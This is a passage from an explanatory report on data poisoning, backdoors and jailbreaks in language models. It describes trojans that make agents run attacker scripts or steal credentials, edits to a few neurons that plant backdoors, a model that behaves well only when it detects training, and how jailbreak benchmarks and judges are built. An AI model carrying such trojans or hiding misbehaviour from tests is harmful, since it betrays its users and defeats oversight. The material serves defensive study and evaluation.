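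The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half of the models, including all of the largest, trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio that meant 260 billion tokens for the largest. The other half were small models trained on half or twice as many tokens per parameter. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus. These were meant to make the model write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 50 means that each token is, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

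The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The largest models had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made no clear difference. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.00016 percent of the largest corpus. An attacker who needed 0.1 percent of that corpus would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

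In a smaller experiment, Souly and colleagues continued pretraining an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and used a different payload, in which the model switches from English to German. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of training steps on poisoned data to learn the behaviour, however much clean data comes in between.

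The main weakness of this evidence is that the payload was gibberish, which does little harm and may be easier to teach than a useful attack. The researchers chose it because they could measure it straight after pretraining. They also did not put the pretrained models through realistic post-training, so the result does not show that such a trojan would reach a finished assistant. It is also uncertain whether 250 web comments would be enough, because the poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while the comments in Graf and colleagues' simulation averaged fewer than 40 words.

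### A trojan that survives post-training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous payload, a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. Since the attacker can change the script at any time, this one fixed command could do almost anything the user's account permits. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1 percent was poisoned. They then turned each model into an assistant that runs commands on a user's computer, using only clean data for supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

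The researchers compared two kinds of trigger. A rare-string trigger is an odd sequence of characters that the attacker must place somewhere the assistant will read it, such as a web page. An ordinary-string trigger occurs naturally on the victim's computer, so the attacker doesn't have to do anything after the model's release. The ordinary trigger in this case was a file path containing a particular company's name.

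The researchers drew 32 responses to each of about 1,000 test prompts containing the trigger. Their headline success rate is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 32 responses contains the payload. The appendix also gives the share of individual responses that contain it. The table shows both figures after post-training, averaged over three training runs.

| Parameters | Ordinary trigger, any of 32 | Ordinary trigger, single response | Rare trigger, any of 32 | Rare trigger, single response |
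|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The 4-billion-parameter model issued the malicious command about half the time in response to the ordinary trigger and less than 2% of the time in response to the rare one. The any-of-32 figure is a reasonable measure for an attacker who needs only one success and can expect the assistant to encounter the trigger many times, but it doesn't measure the risk to one user on one occasion.

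The rare trigger's successes were also concentrated on a minority of prompts. If every response had an independent 1.8 percent chance of containing the payload, about 44 percent of prompts would have had at least one success in 32 responses, but only 10.5 percent did.

The difference between the triggers may be partly due to the test prompts. The prompts with the ordinary trigger were requests to set something up, which can fairly naturally involve downloading and running a script. The prompts with the rare trigger were unrelated tasks, and the researchers had excluded requests to download or install anything. The poisoning clearly caused the malicious commands, since models trained without it never produced them on either set of prompts. It is harder to say how much of the difference comes from the trigger itself.

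The trojan had almost no visible effect without its trigger. The poisoned assistants never issued the malicious command on a standard test of command-line skills, and they issued it in at most 0.06 percent of responses to the rare-trigger prompts with the trigger left out. At 4 billion parameters, the poisoned models averaged 58.5 percent on five general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3 percent for the clean model.

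The figures in the table come from poisoned documents that state the link between trigger and payload as a fact. Documents that imitated conversations with an assistant did much worse, reaching only 3.2 percent with the ordinary trigger at 4 billion parameters on the any-of-32 measure. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean post-training overwrites a learned pattern of response more easily than a learned belief. If so, filters that look for suspicious conversations in web text would miss the more effective kind of poisoned text.

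### The lowest poisoning rate

Hu and colleagues also reduced the amount of poison for the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare trigger. At the lowest rate, 0.0005 percent, the poisoned text came to

0.000005 × 100,000,000,000 = 500,000 tokens

in about 2,500 documents, or 200 tokens each. After post-training, 1.4 percent of the 1,000 prompts produced the payload at least once in 32 responses, which is 14 prompts. The single-response rate was 0.07 percent, or roughly 22 of the 32,000 responses. None of the same tasks produced it without the trigger.

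This shows that a trace of the trojan can survive with very little poison, but the attack is far from reliable, and the result comes from one training run. In a run with 20 times as much poison, the attack worked slightly less often, on 0.8 percent of prompts, and the researchers attribute the difference to chance. With only 250 documents, the attack failed completely in all five runs they tried, across three model sizes and both triggers.

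That failure contradicts Souly and colleagues less directly than it may seem to, because their 250 documents were much longer and contained about eight times as many tokens. Measured in tokens, their successful attack was close in size to the 2,500-document run. But their attack reliably produced gibberish straight after pretraining, while the 2,500-document run only rarely produced a malicious command in a finished assistant.

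### Are larger models easier to poison?

Both studies found that larger models did not need more poison than smaller ones. Souly and colleagues found about the same success at every size, while Hu and colleagues found that success rose with size. Souly and colleagues gave larger models more clean text, whereas Hu and colleagues gave every model the same 100 billion tokens in their main experiments. Another difference is that gibberish was easy enough for all the models to learn, leaving little room for larger ones to do better.

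Hu and colleagues also trained a few models on corpora that grew with model size, which is closer to the earlier design. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, success after post-training was 0.6 percent for the smallest model, 20.8 percent for the middle one and 0.8 percent for the largest, again counting a success if any of 32 responses succeeded. These are single runs, and results varied widely between runs even in the main experiments, so they neither confirm nor refute that success rises with model size. But they make it less certain that the rise would hold in ordinary practice, where larger models get more data.

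Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend for another kind of poisoning. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on comments that favoured one company over a competitor. After pretraining, the preference was about equally strong at every size, but after clean fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40 percent of it and the two largest kept less than 15 percent. This was a general bias with no hidden trigger, so clean training may have had more opportunity to correct it.

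The best-supported conclusion is that using larger models and corpora does not protect against trojans just by diluting the poisoned data. Hu and colleagues expect the most capable models to be at least as vulnerable as the ones they tested, but the most capable models are far larger than any in these experiments and go through much more post-training.

### Instruction data and human feedback

Poisoning a model after pretraining requires access that most people don't have. To poison instruction data, an attacker must write or alter some of the examples used in supervised fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues point out that an attacker could infiltrate the outside contractors who often supply these examples, though they add that researchers have studied how practical this is much less than they have for poisoning web text.

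In their fine-tuning experiment, they trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger was present, a more serious payload than gibberish. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The model still refused harmful requests without the trigger, including those with a similar but incorrect trigger, and its scores on standard benchmarks barely changed. They also cite earlier work in which about 100 poisoned examples were enough to make an older model treat a chosen phrase as negative.

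An attacker who can influence which replies the developer records as better can also plant a trojan through human feedback. This seems to require more poisoned data. According to Clarke and colleagues, earlier attempts to plant a jailbreak backdoor this way failed when less than about 5 percent of the preference data was poisoned. One possible reason is that the feedback affects the assistant only indirectly. The poisoned data must first corrupt the reward model, which must then reward the wrong behaviour often enough for the assistant to learn it.

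### Fine-tuning services

Some companies let customers fine-tune a commercial model by uploading examples, without giving them its parameters. An attacker needs only an account or a way to tamper with an honest customer's data. Souly and colleagues repeated their experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service and again found that the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples.

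A trojan planted this way affects only the customer's version of the model. That limits the damage, but the customer may build a product on that version. If the publisher in the earlier example had fine-tuned a commercial model on the contractor's conversations, the publisher's readers would get an assistant with a trojan, even though the company that made the original model had done nothing wrong.

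### Downloaded models

Someone who publishes a model has the most control. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that research on trojans has mostly assumed an outsider who can poison at most 5 percent of the training data. A malicious publisher can poison any amount, so a defence that works only at low poisoning rates may fail.

Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) showed in *SilentCall* that a publisher could make an assistant that uses tools steal its user's credentials. They fine-tuned two open-weight models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to send the credentials to an attacker once the date reached a chosen year. The trojans worked on at least 99.6 percent of requests with the trigger and activated on at most 0.6 percent without it. The assistants still completed the legitimate task in most cases, and their replies never mentioned the theft. On 18 benchmarks,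 the 8-billion-parameter versions averaged about the same as the original model, but the smaller ones lost around six percentage points.

To find out how many poisoned examples this took, the researchers trained 161 versions of the smaller model. None acquired the trojan with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these were almost half of the data, and most of the versions that acquired it had 1,000 or more. Near the threshold, chance strongly affected the outcome. Four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with almost the same training loss, but their attack success rates ranged from 23 to 99.7 percent.

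The clean examples also helped keep trojans from activating without their trigger. Of the 36 trojaned models trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 activated on no more than 2 percent of requests without the trigger. Only 7 of the 27 models trained on mostly poisoned examples stayed within that limit. A publisher can therefore use too many poisoned examples as well as too few. This fits Clarke and colleagues' account, in which contrast with clean examples ties a behaviour to its trigger.

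An attacker may not need training data. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents Lazarus, a method that plants a trojan by changing fewer than ten neurons. A neuron is one of the small computing units in a model's layers, and a large model has hundreds of thousands or more. The attacker could be someone who uploads altered copies of popular models to a public site, or an employee with permission to change a company's model before release. The researchers, who all work at Microsoft, report that an AI coding assistant, Claude Code running Opus 4.5, discovered the main idea by itself in February 2026.

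Changing seven neurons in an 8-billion-parameter model made the payload appear in at least 98.8 percent of test cases with the trigger. Changing six in a 27-billion-parameter model made it appear in 51.0 to 83.7 percent, depending on how much data the researchers used to fit the change. The payload never appeared in test cases without the trigger. Ordinary performance fell slightly. The larger model completed 41 of 88 command-line tasks before the change and 37 after, but it attempted each task only once, so the difference could be chance. Zeng and colleagues also found that detectors could flag most of the altered models.

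The researchers calculated the success rates from recorded sessions by checking whether the model predicted the payload at the right point. These rates do not measure how often an assistant working freely would run the command. But an attacker who can edit a model directly needs far less computing power than one who has to train it, and does not have to get anything past a developer's data filters.

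## What do jailbreaks and trojans have in common, and where do they differ?

Some researchers treat jailbreaks and trojans as one kind of failure because both appear on inputs that ordinary tests leave out. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) proposes a single training method against both, arguing that a model has far too many possible inputs for developers to search them all.

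This is hard to dispute as a claim about testing. It is less certain that jailbreaks and trojans work alike inside the model, and they differ in ways that matter for defence.

### Failures that random tests miss

Suppose that one input in 100 million makes an assistant misbehave, and that testers draw n inputs at random from ordinary use. The chance that they meet at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁸)ⁿ

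If an assistant fails on one input in 100 million, a million tests have about a 1 percent chance of finding a failure. Over a billion inputs, the chance of at least one failure is 99.995 percent, and the expected number is ten. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that test sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed assistants process billions a day. A developer could therefore test far more thoroughly than usual, find nothing, and still have ten failures on the first day of use.

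Finding no failures in random tests is also weaker evidence that failures are rare than it sounds. After a million random tests without a failure, the developer can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about three in a million, which would still allow 3,000 failures in a billion queries. Wu and Hilton (2024) note in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that random tests of a feasible size can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

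Attackers choose their inputs, so once they know a jailbreak or a trigger, an input that accounts for one in 100 million ordinary queries can make up all of theirs. Wu and Hilton also describe a case that needs no attacker, in which a model checks for signs that it is still in training and behaves well only when it finds them.

The calculation above treats each input as either safe or unsafe, which suits trojans better than jailbreaks. An effective trigger works almost every time, but a harmful request that the assistant normally refuses may have a small chance of success on each try. Jones and colleagues found many such queries, with success probabilities above zero but below 1 percent. These chances add up across different queries as they do over repeated tries. If each of a thousand queries has a chance r = 0.001 of producing a prohibited response, the chance that at least one will do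 so is 63 percent.

These small probabilities make some failures predictable. Jones and colleagues estimated r for each query in a test set and extrapolated from the ten highest values. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. But the method assumes that the test queries resemble the later ones. If none of the 900 queries mentions marmalade, the ten highest values contain no information about what happens when a later query does.

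Importance sampling, another way to estimate rare failures, makes the failure common and then corrects for having done so. Suppose "marmalade" appears in one ordinary conversation in 100 million and always produces a spoiler. Testers who put the word into half of their prompts will see a spoiler in half of their tests. Conversations with the word are 10⁻⁸ / 0.5 = 2 × 10⁻⁸ times as common in ordinary use as in the test, so the estimated failure rate is

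0.5 × 2 × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁻⁸

which is correct. The difficulty is that the testers must already know about marmalade or have some way of finding it.

Wu and Hilton compared importance sampling with methods that extrapolate from a model's internal numbers and so never need a failing example. Their models had only one to four layers, and the "failure" was a particular next token with a true probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Both approaches beat random sampling, and importance sampling did best. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tested a method that splits a rare event into a series of likelier steps. For example, an event with a probability of one in 100 million can be split into four steps, each with a probability of one in 100. This method often beat the best earlier extrapolation method when overestimates and underestimates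 counted equally, but could do worse when underestimates counted for more.

Neither study estimated how likely a full-sized assistant is to give a complete harmful response. For jailbreaks, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites the security researcher Nicholas Carlini's observation that it is unclear how anyone would check that a model had become robust, because finding inputs that make it fail is itself a hard optimisation problem.

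### Triggers that act as jailbreaks

A planted trigger can have the same effect as a jailbreak. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a dishonest worker hired by a developer to compare an assistant's replies. Whenever a secret word was present, the worker marked the more harmful reply as better. The aim was to plant a jailbreak backdoor that would work even on requests the worker never wrote.

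The researchers used a public set of human comparisons from Anthropic and versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They found it easy to corrupt the reward model. Without poisoning, the smaller reward model scored the safer reply higher in 73.1 percent of test conversations. After they poisoned 212 of the comparisons (0.5 percent), it did so in 74.5 percent of ordinary conversations but only 42.5 percent of those containing the word.

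The assistant was harder to corrupt. The trojan appeared only once about 5 percent of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100, were poisoned. The assistant then gave harmful answers when the trigger word was present, even on topics it had not seen in training. Without the word, its answers were about as safe as before. The word had no effect on a model trained on clean data, so it was not a jailbreak on its own.

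The 5 percent figure depends on the set-up. Poisoning 3 percent was enough when reinforcement learning went over the data twice, or when the poison covered a single harmful topic, although in the latter case the trojan worked mostly on that topic. Rando and Tramèr assumed that the developer would reuse the worker's prompts in reinforcement learning and would not check the labels. They credited reinforcement learning with making the trojan universal, because supervised fine-tuning on the same data did not. But Souly and colleagues later planted a similar trojan through supervised fine-tuning alone, so reinforcement learning is not always necessary.

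An attacker may also be able to link a trigger to a weakness the model already has. *Injecting Universal Jailbreak Backdoors into LLMs in Minutes* describes a method that alters a model's parameters so that a trigger produces the internal state the researchers associate with successful jailbreaks.

Fine-tuning can strengthen existing jailbreaks too. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on data that included a small number of harmful examples. Depending on the version of the data, each harmful request came with a jailbreak, a meaningless trigger, a harmless instruction about style, or nothing extra. They then scored the models' answers to 60 harmful requests from 0 (useless to an attacker) to 1 (as useful as possible).

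Jailbreaks that exploit competing objectives generally had limited effect on the original models. After the models were fine-tuned on examples containing them, the same jailbreaks brought scores close to the maximum. Jailbreaks that worked better as prompts also tended to work better in fine-tuning, so Murphy and colleagues suggest that the two weaknesses are connected. They caution that the correlation rests on few data points, since not many of their jailbreaks worked well as prompts alone.

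Their results for harmless-looking triggers are harder to explain. Attackers usually use a trigger to hide bad behaviour, but here it could also make the behaviour worse. GPT-4o scored about 0.35 after fine-tuning on plain harmful examples and 0.7 or more when the examples included a style instruction as the trigger. The effect was inconsistent in two smaller open-weight models, and the researchers do not know its cause. A trigger may let training change the model's behaviour in one context without overcoming the refusals it has learned everywhere else.

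A single failure can therefore be both a jailbreak and a trojan. However, the researchers created this overlap deliberately, so these experiments do not show that ordinary jailbreaks work like ordinary trojans.

### Trojans that nobody planted

Normally trained models can also have backdoors that nobody deliberately planted. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched 56 models downloaded from the internet and found 315 of what they call natural backdoors. In one model that classified film reviews as positive or negative, adding the word "tomatoes" could reverse the classification of 90 percent of test reviews. In an image classifier, a patch covering 0.9 percent of the picture produced the same wrong label for 93.8 percent of 50,000 images. Tao and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to the make-up of the training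 data.

Their definition requires that one fixed change fools the model on most inputs, that the model is otherwise accurate, and that a person would still classify the altered input correctly. Researchers who study assistants use the term more loosely, for any string that causes bad behaviour although nobody planted it.

Rando and Vaiter (2026), in *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs*, measured how hard such strings are to find. (This is Marco Rando, not the Javier Rando who worked with Tramèr.) They took the openings of 50 harmful answers and searched for a string that would make a model produce each one. The objective was the same as in GCG, the automatic search by Zou and colleagues, except that the prompt contained no request, only 100 tokens of junk. Their deliberately crude search tried random changes to the string and kept the ones that helped, without using gradients. A search counted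 as a success if, at any point, the model produced an answer that another language model gave full marks for both harmfulness and relevance.

| Model | Targets on which the search succeeded | Average evaluations in successful searches |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 52% | 49,000 |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 62% | 34,000 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64% | 38,000 |
| Mistral 7B | 90% | 18,000 |

Finding junk strings seems to be harder than finding ordinary jailbreaks. Rando and Vaiter cite earlier work in which a similar random search, helped by a readable request and a well-designed template, succeeded on every target with far fewer evaluations. They did not run the two searches side by side, so the size of the gap is uncertain. It makes sense that junk strings would be harder to find, though, because without a request the string has to determine the topic of the answer as well as get past refusal. The four models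 are small and date from 2023 and 2024, so the experiment does not show whether the search would work on a current commercial assistant.

Rando and Vaiter interpret the strings as natural backdoors that emerged during training. Their evidence is that the models assign the strings much lower probability than normal text, which suggests that the strings rarely or never occurred in the training data. This evidence is weak because almost any random string of tokens would have a very low probability. And if a string never occurred in training, the model can't have learned to associate it with harmful answers the way it learns a planted trigger.

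A simpler explanation is that there are so many possible strings. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵⁰ strings of 100 tokens, and it would be surprising if none of them produced a given harmful opening. Zou and colleagues had already used unreadable prompts to make models output exact harmful strings in 2023, which they called an adversarial attack. The junk strings also differ from typical triggers. No single token in them mattered much, and the search produced each string for one particular answer, whereas Tao and colleagues' definition requires one change that works on many inputs.

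Some other accidental triggers fit the name better. *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* (2024), which first suggested to Rando and Vaiter that such strings exist, found that certain odd tokens recur in the results of automatic attack searches. Some are glitch tokens, which are in the model's vocabulary but were missing from its training text, so the model never properly learned to handle them. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) notes that glitch tokens arise by accident and not through a search that takes a lot of computation.

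Common tokens can also cause safety failures. *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (2024) describes a tiny formatting mistake, easy for an engineer to make, that caused open-weight models to answer harmful requests. The likely cause is the contexts in which the tokens involved appeared in pretraining text.

In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) distinguish these cases from ordinary adversarial inputs. They studied models that analyse and write computer code, and found that natural backdoors were common across 44 combinations of model, task and target. A natural trigger in their sense might be a variable name that happened to occur with one label in the training data and that the model learned to use as a shortcut. An adversarial input, by contrast, exploits the model's sensitivity and need not match any pattern in the data.

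By that standard, "natural backdoor" describes a real kind of failure when researchers can trace the trigger to a pattern in the training data or a flaw in the vocabulary. Applied to Rando and Vaiter's strings, it is mostly a new label for adversarial inputs. The distinction could matter in practice because a developer might remove a misleading shortcut by balancing the data, but there is no obvious shortcut to remove when one string out of 10⁴⁵⁰ happens to work. In either case, finding a string that behaves like a trigger does not prove that anybody tampered with the model.

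### What a trigger does inside a model

Jailbreaks and trojans would share more than their outward form if planted triggers worked through parts of the model that already served other purposes. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues tested this in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), using three models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. The models' developers had planted harmless trojans during pretraining that make the models switch from English to French or German when given certain three-word Latin phrases.

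The researchers examined attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They ran a model on English text with a fake Latin phrase, replaced one head's activations with its average activations for the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the French or German continuation became. They then repeated this without any trigger, comparing English text with text already in French or German. They identified the ten heads that mattered most for the trigger and the ten that mattered most for ordinary French or German.

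They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index:

J = number of heads on both lists / number of heads on at least one list

Across the models and languages, the overlap between the two lists ranged from 0.18 (three shared heads, or 3/17) to 0.43 (six shared heads, or 6/14), while chance alone would give less than 0.01. The trigger therefore relied substantially on components that the model already used to choose a language, although four to seven of its ten main heads were not on the other list.

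In a second check, disabling the shared heads made German text harder for the models to predict, with or without the trigger, but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that the models default to French because so much of their training data was in French.

The overlap resembles what Arditi and colleagues saw when a jailbreak suffix weakened a small model's refusal direction. In both cases, a few unusual words acted on a mechanism that the model also used for ordinary inputs. A jailbreak backdoor could plausibly suppress refusal in the same way. However, these models switch languages anyway, and Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful trojans reuse existing components or need their own. For a payload such as a command that contacts a particular attacker's server, the model must learn at least some of the details from the poisoned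 data.

### Where jailbreaks and trojans differ

Someone plants a trojan deliberately, and this affects both prevention and testing. A developer can try to prevent trojans by controlling who supplies training data and who can change the model's parameters, but these controls don't protect against jailbreaks.

The planter can also choose a trigger that the tests are sure to miss. The figure of 1 percent for a million tests assumes that failing inputs turn up at random in ordinary use, in which case more tests help. If the contractor knows that no tester will ever mention marmalade, another million tests of the same kind will not help. Weaknesses to jailbreaks may be rare in tests, but nobody has made them rare on purpose. Attackers often share the jailbreaks they find, which gives developers a chance to notice and respond, whereas the contractor can keep the trigger secret and may need to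 use it only once.

The harmful request is usually easier to see in a jailbreak than in a trojan attack. The user of a jailbreak has to ask for the forbidden content, even if a cipher disguises it, so a filter has something to detect. Rando and Vaiter's junk strings are an exception. With a trojan, the user may be honest and the request harmless. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the trigger was a company's name in a file path, and in Pallakonda and colleagues' it was a date. Jailbreak backdoors fall in between, since the trigger may look innocent but the harmful request is still in the prompt.

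Whoever plants a trojan can make the model do almost anything, including things its user doesn't want, such as stealing the user's credentials, favouring a company or producing gibberish. A jailbreak, by contrast, uses the model's existing abilities to give users something they asked for.

For the same reason, better refusal training helps much less against trojans than against jailbreaks. A model could refuse every harmful request and still run a malicious command during an ordinary task, because nobody asked it for anything it had learned to refuse. Even when a trojan makes a model comply with harmful requests, its refusals without the trigger are little evidence that it has no trojan. In Rando and Tramèr's experiment, as the poisoned share of the training data rose, answers to prompts without the secret word stayed about as safe on average. A base model that has never learned to refuse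 can't be jailbroken, but it can still have a trojan, as Souly and colleagues' pretrained models did.

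## How is resistance to jailbreaks measured?

Testers measure how well an assistant resists jailbreaks by combining a set of harmful requests with a set of attacks, sending each combination one or more times, and having a judge score the answers. A careful test also includes harmless requests, to check that the assistant still answers them. Each of these choices can make the same model look resistant or vulnerable.

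### Requests and attacks

Some harmful requests are much easier for models to refuse than others. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, listed six models' scores on Stanford University's HELM Safety benchmark, where 1 is the best possible score. The models scored between 0.92 and 1.00 on one set of requests, SimpleSafetyTests, and between 0.40 and 0.98 on another, HarmBench. xAI's Grok 4 scored lowest on both.

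The wording of a request matters even within one subject. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by the research nonprofit FAR.AI that uses 360 requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Half have a plainly harmful purpose, and the other half ask for technical details that are dangerous in themselves, without stating a purpose. The researchers first sent every request ten times without a jailbreak. Grok 4.5 gave a harmful answer at least once to 15 of the 180 technical requests and to none of the plainly harmful ones, so a test with only plainly harmful requests would have given it a perfect score.

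MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* presents a benchmark that scores each model's safety with and without jailbreaks. The same judge is used both times, so a drop in score can't come from switching to a stricter judge. Most models score lower under attack, and across 39 text models the average safety score fell by 19.81 percentage points.

An attack set can also be unfair to some models. If testers develop prompts against one company's assistant and keep the ones that work, that assistant will look worse than its competitors. Knight, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) tried to limit this bias in *FORTRESS* by having experts write 500 adversarial prompts against models from several developers, with about a fifth for each of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and the rest for other developers. Attack sets also go out of date, because developers patch their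 models against the exact prompts that circulate publicly.

Testers must also decide whether to attack a model alone or the whole product it is part of. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that tests commercial models through their developers' own services, which may include filters. The index tests open-weight models without safeguard classifiers, since an attacker who runs such a model can leave them out. This is realistic, but a gap between the two groups may come from the filters rather than better refusal training.

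### The number of tries

An attacker whose request fails can usually send it again. Arena, a company that ranks AI models, gave 735 harmful requests to 15 open-weight models that could use tools, running each request five times without any special jailbreaks. According to *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, the models complied in about 15 percent of single runs on average, but complied at least once in five runs for 28.8 percent of requests. For the least resistant model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, the figures were 44.2 and 68.3 percent.

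The increase is smaller than independent tries would produce. If every run had a 44.2 percent chance of compliance, five runs would succeed at least once for

1 − (1 − 0.442)⁵ ≈ 95 percent

of requests. The likely reason for the lower figure is that the model refuses some requests nearly every time and often complies with others. Anyone who estimates the effect of repeated tries from a single average will therefore tend to overestimate it.

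A jailbreaking contest can produce very different success rates depending on whether its organisers count messages or participants. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes the security company's test results, covers a public contest from November 2026. Participants sent 5.7 million messages, of which 2.8 percent broke a model's safeguards. But 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, or 26 percent, succeeded at least once. The participant rate is a better guide to how many people could break at least one of the models if they kept trying.

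### The judge

Early tests often counted a response as a refusal if it contained a word such as "sorry", but Knight and colleagues point out that a model may apologise and then give the harmful answer anyway. Such tests can also mistake an unhelpful answer for a successful jailbreak. Suppose a reader uses a jailbreak to ask a publisher's assistant who killed the colonel, and it replies, "Of course! The killer was someone the colonel had met." The test would not count this as a refusal, even though the reply does not reveal the ending.

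The 2024 StrongREJECT paper called such cases empty jailbreaks. It found that many published success rates were too high because judges gave credit for any answer that was not a refusal, even if it was too vague or inaccurate to help anyone. It also found that jailbreaks that got past refusal often made the model less capable, although Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that stronger models lose less capability.

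Newer tests use more detailed criteria. Knight and colleagues had experts write four to seven yes-or-no questions for each adversarial prompt about what a harmful answer would contain. A panel of language models then used these questions to grade the answers. FAR.AI uses one language model to score each answer for compliance, relevance to the request, and the share of expected harmful details it includes. An answer counts as a successful jailbreak only if it scores at least 0.75 on each of the first two measures and at least 0.5 on the third.

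To check this judge, Timm and colleagues labelled 600 responses by hand. The judge wrongly counted 2.3 percent of the safe responses as successful jailbreaks and missed 23.6 percent of the real ones. If t is the true success rate of an attack, f the share of safe responses that the judge wrongly counts, and m the share of real successes that it misses, then

measured success rate = t(1 − m) + (1 − t)f

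With FAR.AI's error rates, an attack that works 90 percent of the time would appear to work 69 percent of the time. One that works 0.5 percent of the time would appear to work 2.7 percent of the time, and nearly all of its apparent successes would be mistakes. Comparisons between models that resist most attacks are therefore especially sensitive to the choice of judge. The error rates may also vary from one attack to another, since a judge probably misses fewer obvious successes than borderline ones.

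Judging is harder when an assistant can use tools, because it can do harm before it replies. In 29.5 percent of cases in Arena's test, the model took an action with a tool and then refused in its final message, so a judge that read only that message would have recorded a refusal.

### Harmless requests

To measure over-refusal, Knight and colleagues paired each adversarial prompt with a harmless one on a similar subject. For example, one adversarial prompt asks for an updated version of a famous robbery in which the thieves defeat modern security systems, and its harmless partner asks only for an account of the original. Results for four models from 2024 and early 2025 show how much the two scores can differ. Both scores run from 0 to 100, and lower is better.

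| Model | Risk on adversarial prompts | Refusal of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.1 | 21.8 |
| OpenAI o1 | 21.7 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.3 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.1 | 0.06 |

Whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1 did better depends on how much each type of error matters. o1 ranks higher if both scores count equally, but Claude ranks higher if the risk score carries 80 percent of the weight. Artificial Analysis also gives refusals of harmful requests more weight in its index, and justifies this by limiting the test to harms that nearly everyone condemns. That weighting is reasonable for weapons, but it would suit a general assistant less well if most of its users asked innocent questions that sounded dangerous.

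### Success rates on a fixed set

Testers can report resistance in at least three ways: the success rate of a fixed set of attacks, the time an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, or the money an attacker would have to spend to find one.

A success rate on a fixed test set is the easiest measure to repeat when a new model appears. Gray Swan runs two such tests, with jailbreaks aimed at chemical and biological weapons. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, failed in 1.4 percent of single attempts on the chemical test and 2.9 percent on the biological one. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released the same month, failed in 5.7 and 6.2 percent, respectively. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them.

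But an average doesn't show how the successes are distributed. Suppose 100 attacks each work on 2 percent of requests against one model, while against another model two attacks work on every request and the other 98 never work. The average attack success rate is 2 percent for both models. An attacker would much prefer the second, because either working attack would get the model to answer every question in a long project. The other two measures therefore focus on universal jailbreaks.

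### Expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models with the cooperation of leading developers, measures how long its own experts take to find universal jailbreaks. It looks for jailbreaks that extract prohibited information about as accurate as a similar model without safeguards would give. The institute had found one for every system it had tested by the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which summarises two years of testing, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

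The trends report compares two leading systems released six months apart. For the earlier one, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack that worked on requests about biological misuse. For the later one, the experts needed more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and had to invent a new attack. Once found, the attacks worked about equally well.

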